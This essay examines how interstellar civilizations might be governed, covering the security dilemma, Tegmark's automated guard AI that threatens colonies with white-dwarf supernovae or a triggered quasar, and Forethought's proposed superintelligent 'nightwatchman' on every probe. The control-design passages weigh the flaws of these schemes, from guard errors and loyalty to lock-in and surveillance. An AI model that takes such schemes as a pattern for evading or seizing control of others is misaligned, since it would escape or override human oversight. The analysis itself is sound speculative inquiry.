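Unlike a bargain between two willing partners, a government needs many regions to accept one authority. The astronomers Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, think this would be impossible across interstellar distances. They were preparing to look for the waste heat of alien civilizations and wanted to rebut the idea that aliens are absent because they all choose to stay home. They call this idea the "monocultural fallacy" because it treats a whole species as a single culture.

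Wright and colleagues argue that a shared culture depends on coordination, which becomes harder as messages slow down and the threat of force becomes remote. European powers kept some overseas colonies in line only at great military expense. Wright and colleagues conclude that an interstellar conqueror could not rule colonies farther away than light travels in one lifetime. Beyond that distance, they expect a "supercivilization", a collection of separate cultures that resemble one another only because they have a common origin.

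If nobody can govern these cultures, they might fight. In *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018), Phil Torres, who writes about existential risk, predicts that settlers will evolve and re-engineer themselves into many species that can barely understand one another. Without trust, each will see its neighbors' defenses as possible preparations for attack and arm itself in response, even if all of them want peace. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. On Earth, the usual remedy is what Thomas Hobbes called a Leviathan, a government strong enough to keep the peace. But Torres points out that police are of little use if they arrive three weeks late, and a signal to Gliese 581 d, a fairly close planet, takes 20 years.

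Torres doubts that the threat of retaliation could replace a government. With billions of civilizations, a victim might not know whom to strike back at. New weapons have also often appeared before defenses against them. A peaceful civilization might then attack first out of fear.

Torres also set out the argument in a longer paper, which Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) reconstructs. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* notes that the premises show only that nobody could rule out a catastrophic war, although Torres sometimes seems to mean that such a war is likely. Torres considers whether trade could keep the peace without a government, and answers that nothing guarantees the colonies would trade. Tegmark's account of matter supports that answer, at least for trade in goods. But *Thomas Hobbes in Space* also suggests that isolation should make war less likely, because colonies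 that share no resources and rarely talk have little to fight about.

Ćirković (2018) makes a similar point in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres. Attackers would have to cross light-years to reach defenders who knew the ground and could concentrate their forces. Defenders who were losing could destroy whatever the attackers wanted, apart from the star. As long as even 1 percent of the Galaxy's stars remained unclaimed, attackers could take billions of undefended ones instead. This last argument is weaker in Tegmark's future, where ambitious civilizations eventually claim almost everything. Ćirković replies that a civilization in a full galaxy might do better to look for undefended matter in nearby galaxies, but those could fill up too.

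Ćirković considers communication delays of minutes or hours within the Solar System trivial for government. He compares delays of years or decades between nearby stars to those that ancient empires coped with, especially if people live longer. He concedes that delays would have at least some of the consequences that Torres fears, but only if they lasted millennia or more. This concession is important for Tegmark's scenario because a hub that ruled a whole galaxy would face such delays.

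Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, counts Torres among several recent writers who expect space settlement to cause enormous suffering, but takes neither side in the continuing dispute.

Order may also be possible without a ruler. The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* argues that no single capital could govern in the ordinary sense across such delays, and that settlements would rely on shared technical standards, local authority and later checks. Contracts could pay out automatically when sensors confirmed that someone had met the terms, and settlements could enforce an embargo by letting access codes expire. These methods suit settlements in the Solar System that depend on one another's equipment, but a self-sufficient node at the technological plateau could ignore an expired code.

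### Which arguments apply to long-lived machines

Wright and colleagues measured the reach of power in human lifetimes. If a ruler lasted a million years, the distance light travels in one lifetime would cover the whole Galaxy. But Wright and colleagues also say that coordination fails when messages take much longer to arrive than cultures take to change, and machines might change quickly. Tegmark calculates that a tenth of a second would feel like four months to a small AI that performs an operation every billionth of a second. Even if such an AI lived long enough to wait 52,000 years, the wait would feel like about five trillion years.

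Machines could avoid this by running slowly, as long as the others did too. A mind that discounted the future by 8 percent for each year it experienced, and ran 10,000 times slower than the world around it, would discount by only 0.0008 percent per calendar year. That is low enough to cooperate with a partner at the center of the Galaxy. But running slowly would not reduce outside dangers. Krugman proved a related result for trade. Interest on a cargo depends on the time that passes on the planets, not the shorter time aboard a fast ship, because the merchant could have invested the money in a bond at home.

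Torres's argument depends partly on biology. Machines could copy their goals exactly and check the copies for errors, so their colonies need not diverge as species do. But a hub could not be sure that a node 26,000 light-years away still had its original goals, because the latest news from the node would be 26,000 years old. The security dilemma requires only this uncertainty, so it could arise even between machines whose goals had never changed.

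Ćirković argues that aggression and attachment to territory come from natural selection, so minds that no longer evolve in that way should lose them. Uploaded minds that can copy themselves easily have no genes to pass on and little need to compete. He admits that differing goals could still cause conflict, but says that anyone who expects them to cause wars must show why. But he also argues in the same paper that an AI devoted to making spaceships would defeat one devoted to making paperclips and fill the universe with its own values. This too is a form of natural selection, among civilizations, and it would favor those that seize matter. His argument therefore gives a reason to expect less war from hatred and pride, but not from competition for resources.

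Human politics could still matter a great deal at the start. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (Haqq-Misra, 2023) examines what would limit governments that send missions to other stars. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, but lets them keep jurisdiction over the objects and people they send there. It also requires them to supervise private missions continuously, which would be difficult across light-years.

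Haqq-Misra's working hypothesis, based on past treaties, is that major spacefaring countries will resist any new body with power over them and any duty to share resources equally. No country able to launch spacecraft has joined the Moon Agreement of 1979, which would have placed lunar resources under an international regime. He treats it as a firmer limit that a system of government for space must be technically possible and sustainable, with a plausible political path to it from the present. Even under such a system, he expects communication delays to force missions to make some of their own decisions.

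These constraints apply to human states and would not bind machines millions of years from now, but they make it less likely that a single founder will write the instructions for every probe. If countries refuse to give up power to a common authority, their probes may have rival goals, and each pair of rivals would have to reach an agreement after the long delays had begun.

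## Threats and local guards: astrophysical estimates and proposed designs

When neither rewards nor agreements win a node's cooperation, a hub could use force. Tegmark describes this option in "Controlling with the Stick", part of chapter 6, where he expands his comparison with Rome. The empire's subjects valued its technology, infrastructure and defense, but they also knew that local troops and officials could punish rebellion or unpaid taxes almost immediately.

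The hub's guard AI would also collect taxes. In Tegmark's example, the guard checks whether the node has delivered its monthly quota of "cosmic bitcoins", mathematical proofs or some other payment, and triggers the node's destruction if it has not.

A local guard can respond quickly to a missed quota, but changes to the rules would still travel no faster than light. If a hub 26,000 light-years away raised the quota, the guard would learn of it 26,000 years later. A node that asked for relief after a disaster would wait 52,000 years for an answer, during which the guard would check the quota 624,000 times. The guard might even keep collecting for a hub that no longer existed. The hub would need to write rules that still made sense tens of thousands of years later, and it could never revise them for galaxies that cosmic expansion had carried out of contact.

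### Exploding a white dwarf

Tegmark suggests that a hub could control a node the size of a solar system by placing a white dwarf near it. A white dwarf is the burnt-out core of a star, usually made of carbon and oxygen, with roughly the mass of the Sun in a ball the size of Earth. The hub would bring its mass very close to the Chandrasekhar limit, about 1.4 solar masses. The guard would then only need to add some more matter to make the star explode as a type Ia supernova.

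The limit exists because a white dwarf no longer produces heat by fusion, so the pressure of its tightly packed electrons has to hold it up. Extra mass squeezes the star and pushes the electrons closer to the speed of light, where their pressure rises too slowly to balance gravity. The physicist Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar showed that an ordinary white dwarf can't support itself above this mass. Whether such a star explodes depends on what it is made of, though Tegmark also credits Chandrasekhar with proving that it would.

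In a star of carbon and oxygen, the carbon starts to fuse just before the star reaches the limit. The matter in a white dwarf barely expands when heated, so it doesn't cool itself as ordinary gas would, and the fusion speeds up until it tears the star apart. In a star of oxygen and neon, atomic nuclei first absorb some of the electrons that support the star, which then probably collapses into a neutron star. Most of the energy escapes as neutrinos, which pass through planets almost unhindered.

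A hub would therefore need a white dwarf made of carbon and oxygen, and it would have to add matter carefully. A typical white dwarf has about 0.6 solar masses and needs another 0.8, or about 270,000 Earths. If the matter is added too fast, carbon can ignite near the surface and burn into oxygen and neon without exploding, which leaves a star that collapses. Even a well-prepared star might not explode on command, because in standard models the carbon simmers for centuries before it explodes. A quicker trigger may be possible in a lighter white dwarf, where an exploding surface layer of helium can send a shock inward that detonates the carbon within seconds. Many astronomers now think that a large share of type Ia supernovae start this way.

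Tegmark doesn't say how close the star must be. A rough calculation, which is not his, gives an idea. The explosion releases about 10⁴⁴ joules, mostly as the motion of debris. A planet of radius R at distance d intercepts a fraction

πR² / 4πd² = (R/2d)²

of this energy. For a planet the size of Earth at 1 astronomical unit (the distance from Earth to the Sun), the fraction is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the planet receives 4.5 × 10³⁴ joules. That is about 200 times the energy that binds Earth together. Because the energy falls with the square of the distance, the two are equal near 14 astronomical units, between the orbits of Saturn and Uranus. The true limit is probably closer in, since vaporized rock would carry some of the energy away.

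A white dwarf at that distance would make the system a double star. Planets in such a system keep stable orbits around one star only out to about a quarter of the distance between the two stars, here about 3.5 astronomical units. The hub could hardly move a white dwarf into a settled system without wrecking it, so it would have to put the node in a suitable double star from the start.

Wrecking a node takes less energy than breaking up a planet. An exploding white dwarf could boil away Earth's oceans from about 3,500 astronomical units if Earth absorbed all the energy that reached it. At one light-year, the same explosion would vaporize only about three meters of rock. A white dwarf is therefore a credible threat within a planetary system, but at the usual distances between stars it would endanger surface life and exposed equipment more than a whole civilization of machines.

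### Lighting a quasar

For a node the size of a galaxy, Tegmark proposes putting many compact objects into tight orbits around the central black hole. The guard could turn them into gas by colliding them. As the gas fell into the black hole, it would heat up and shine as a quasar, the brightest kind of active galactic nucleus. Tegmark thinks this could make much of the galaxy uninhabitable.

A black hole's brightness has a normal maximum, the Eddington luminosity, at which the outward push of light on the gas balances the inward pull of gravity. Waas, Perlman and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Supermassive Black Holes on Exoplanet Habitability*, give it as about 33,000 times the Sun's brightness for each solar mass in the black hole. The Milky Way's black hole, at about 4 million solar masses, could therefore reach 130 billion times the Sun's brightness, or 5 × 10³⁷ watts. Spread over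 a sphere with a radius of 26,000 light-years, our distance from the center, this comes to

5 × 10³⁷ W / 4πd² ≈ 0.00007 watts per square meter,

some 20 million times less than sunlight on Earth. The quasar would outshine the Sun as seen from Earth only for planets within about six light-years of it. (Only the formula for maximum brightness comes from Waas and colleagues.)

Total brightness understates the danger to living things, because quasars give off much of their energy as ultraviolet light and X-rays. Even so, *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2025) reports that most estimates limit the harm from an active galactic nucleus to within a few parsecs (one parsec is 3.26 light-years), although a 2017 study with pessimistic assumptions found serious loss of atmosphere out to 1,000 parsecs. Dust between us and the galactic center may also block some of the ultraviolet light and lower-energy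 X-rays, according to *Placing the Solar System in its Astrophysical Context* (2025).

Waas and colleagues studied a different danger, the winds that active nuclei drive outward at around a tenth of the speed of light. They calculated the effects on Earth-like planets for black holes of many masses. The results depend on what happens when the wind hits the gas between the stars. If the wind keeps its energy, about 5 percent of the nucleus's power goes into it, and the damage reaches these distances, converted here to light-years:

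| Mass of black hole | Heat drives off the air | Wind strips as much air as Earth has | Planet loses 90% of its ozone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 million Suns (Milky Way) | 650 | 1,300 | 3,300 |
| 280 million Suns | 4,900 | 9,800 | 26,000 |
| 6.5 billion Suns (the galaxy M87) | 23,000 | 49,000 | 130,000 |

If the wind instead radiates most of its energy away, ozone loss in the Milky Way reaches only about 360 light-years.

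So Tegmark's claim fits galaxies with giant black holes much better than ours. A circle 3,300 light-years in radius covers less than half a percent of the Milky Way's disk, though stars are most crowded there. The figures are also closer to upper limits than to forecasts. Waas and colleagues assume that the black hole shines at its maximum, though quasars typically reach 1 to 10 percent of it. They also assume that all the wind energy striking a planet heats or removes its air. Barnes, Lewis and Salcido (2026), in *Life in the Cosmic Neighbourhood*, agree that a quasar can strip a planet of its atmosphere and even its ocean over long periods. They compared habitability across simulated galaxies and found that today's Milky Way has a low probability of cosmic catastrophes. That finding concerns natural events, but it suggests that a hub would have to create almost all of the danger itself.

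Doing so would be slow and would take a lot of matter. The calculations for stripping air add up the wind's effect over the time a black hole needs to grow substantially, about 50 million years at maximum brightness. In that time the Milky Way's black hole would swallow nearly 5 million solar masses, more than it contains now, and the guard would need all of that in reserve. Ozone loss could happen much faster, but only after the wind arrived, and even at a tenth of light speed the wind would take 33,000 years to travel 3,300 light-years.

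All these models are about whether planets could support life like Earth's. Machines don't need ozone or air, and the quasar would barely affect most machine nodes in a galaxy like ours, though it would look bright in the sky.

The quasar also brings back the delay that local guards were supposed to remove. A guard at the galactic center would learn of a rebellion near the Sun 26,000 years late, and the first radiation would take another 26,000 years to reach the rebels. It would also harm obedient nodes, especially those nearest the center, while rebels at the galaxy's edge might hardly notice it. The shared danger might encourage nodes to police one another, but the nodes most at risk would be too far from the edge to have much influence there.

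### What a simple guard can judge

Besides keeping the guard loyal, simplicity makes the threat more believable. A hub that destroys a node loses all the node's future contributions, so if it decided each case separately, it might prefer to forgive, and the node could count on that. The node couldn't expect forgiveness from an automatic guard, which never reconsiders.

For the same reason, its mistakes are final. Suppose that surviving is worth V to the node and the tax costs it T. The guard destroys a disobedient node with probability q, and an obedient one by mistake with probability p. Then obeying is worth (1 − p)V − T and disobeying is worth (1 − q)V, so the node does better to obey only if

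T < (q − p)V.

With a perfect guard, the hub could demand almost everything the node has. With q = 0.6 and p = 0.1, it could demand at most half. False alarms thus weaken the threat as well as destroying loyal nodes. They would also have to be extraordinarily rare. A guard that checks a quota every month makes 12 billion checks in a billion years. To give an obedient node a 99 percent chance of surviving them all, it could make a fatal mistake in no more than about one check in a trillion. (This model and its numbers are illustrations, not Tegmark's.)

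A supernova would also scatter matter the hub wants, including the node's and the white dwarf's. Even if the guard never fired, every node would tie up 1.4 solar masses in a bomb, more than the mass of our Solar System.

Tegmark chose his examples of taxes well, because even a simple program can check a digital payment or a mathematical proof. It could not easily tell whether the proof was interesting. If it could not understand what a superintelligent node was doing, it also could not tell whether the node was building a weapon, planning a revolt or running a forbidden experiment. Strict rules would punish harmless novelties, and loose ones would permit harmful activities that their author never imagined. Tegmark's guard might collect a tax reliably, but he also wants it to monitor "whether all rules are obeyed", and for many rules that takes intelligence. A guard intelligent enough to judge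 the node would need some other guarantee of its loyalty.

### The nightwatchman

A newer proposal from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to superintelligence, accepts the need for a clever guard. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (August 2026) would put a superintelligent guard on every probe that leaves the Solar System. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state," which only protects people's rights and property, enforces contracts and defends against attack. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* had already applied the idea to Earth, where such an artificial superintelligence (ASI) might be central to a treaty between the United States and China.

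Forethought took the space version from a supplement to *AI 2040*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) published in July to recommend how the world should handle AI. In it, governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The supplement, which the AI Futures Project lists under "speculative analysis", mentions a nightwatchman in passing as a way to stop colonies from sending probes to seize others' resources. Forethought expands this into a general system of law.

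It first argues that punishment from a distance would fail. If an aggressor conquered a galaxy, the neighbors might need millions of years to find out and prepare a response. Each would also prefer to strengthen its own defenses and leave punishment to others. In a footnote, Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with delays of up to about three months, the length of a voyage from England to Australia in the 19th century. By that standard, even the nearest star is much too far away to rule from Earth.

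Some crimes would also leave nobody to punish the offender. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* separates disasters that stay on one planet, such as nuclear war, from those that could spread between star systems. The most extreme is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would expand at the speed of light and destroy all particles in its path. Nobody knows whether a civilization could trigger it, although Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25 percent chance that one could. Forethought's other main worries are colonies that waste resources in a race to claim more, and colonies that create suffering on an enormous scale. It argues that across billions of galaxies, even rare failures of these two kinds become practically certain.

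The nightwatchman would therefore act before a violation. It would keep enough power to overrule everyone else in its colony, monitor heavy industry and large computers, and ensure that any new superintelligence was either loyal to it or unable to interfere with it. No probe could leave without a copy of the nightwatchman, so the system would spread as fast as the settlers did. Its rules would cover only property rights, the destruction of the universe and astronomical suffering. Colonists could otherwise live as they liked.

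| | Tegmark's guard AI | Nightwatchman |
|---|---|---|
| Works for | The hub | A universal code |
| Purpose | To make the node pay and obey | To prevent a few extreme harms |
| Intelligence | Deliberately simple | Superintelligent |
| Acts | After a violation | Before a violation |
| Method | Destroys the node | Monitors the colony and blocks forbidden acts |

The nightwatchman has a narrower purpose than Tegmark's guard but far greater powers. A faulty guard could only destroy its node or fail to destroy it, while a faulty nightwatchman could rule the node. But the design answers Torres's objection that police would arrive too late, because the nightwatchman would already be there. It could also enforce contracts between star systems if both sides agreed, which would make possible bargains that even patient partners could not keep unaided. Forethought's example is a deal in which Earl on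 Earth and Andy in Andromeda each run computations that the other values. Without a nightwatchman, Andy could cheat for two million years before Earl found out. Forethought also suggests, more tentatively, that the nightwatchman could collect taxes for public goods, which would bring it closer to Tegmark's guard.

### Objections to the nightwatchman

Forethought itself raises the main objections, including lock-in, the danger of making a bad code permanent. A code that was too broad or too hard to change could stop moral progress, but hostile groups could find gaps in a code that was too narrow or rewrite one that was too easy to change.

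A nightwatchman that worked perfectly would enforce property rights whether or not they were fair, so much could depend on the original terms. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* criticizes the supplement's plan to give people claims on space that they can sell, because those who are rich when superintelligence arrives could buy up other people's galaxies. Since lifespan ultimately depends on resources, the owner of a thousand galaxies might live about a thousand times as long as the owner of one. The supplement considers a waiting period before sales and handing out resources in stages, for example 10 percent now, 10 percent in a century and 10 percent in a millennium. The critic would ban sales altogether or leave most of space unallocated.

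Forethought would let legitimate authorities update the code, for example after a vote by everyone. But a Galaxy-wide vote counted at the center would take about 100,000 years, from when voters at the edge send their ballots to when they receive the result. Forethought acknowledges that distant settlements will eventually stop receiving updates. It hopes they won't need new warnings about ways to destroy the universe, because science should be nearly complete before expansion begins.

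The code would also need almost perfect enforcement. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, over all civilizations and all of the future, to be well below one. If each of the 10²⁰ stars in Bostrom's higher estimate of those within reach had a nightwatchman, the chance of any given nightwatchman ever failing would have to be far below one in 10²⁰. Forethought thinks backups, error correction and mathematically verified software may make this possible.

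Those methods protect better against random faults than against a mistake in the design, which every copy would share. Forethought suggests using several different designs, but notes that more designs mean a higher chance that at least one is flawed. As an illustration with numbers that are not Forethought's, suppose each design has an independent 1 percent chance of a fatal flaw. With one design, the chance that every nightwatchman is flawed is 1 percent. With ten designs, that chance is practically zero, but the chance that some colonies have a flawed one rises to almost 10 percent. Variety is therefore safer if the main fear is that the guards will seize power everywhere, but one well-tested design may be better if a single unguarded colony could destroy the universe.

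The last objection is surveillance. Forethought accepts that the nightwatchman might have to watch every large industrial site in a star system, and that some people would value such a future less. It says nobody should trust a present-day government with this power, and it would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code. It also suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once cosmic expansion had carried the galaxies too far apart for a disaster in one to reach the others, though nothing would then prevent extreme suffering within a galaxy.

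A reader's reply to *A nightwatchman on every probe* on the Effective Altruism Forum recommends learning more before anyone leaves. People could receive ten times more resources at each step, and everyone could see what went wrong before the next one. This would reveal some problems while help was still near, but not those that appear only at great distances.

The order of departure matters most. Forethought warns that if capable probes leave first, nightwatchmen sent later may be unable to catch the probes or overpower the colonies they establish. Every power able to launch such a probe would therefore have to accept the system before any launch, but Haqq-Misra expects major spacefaring countries to resist this kind of authority.
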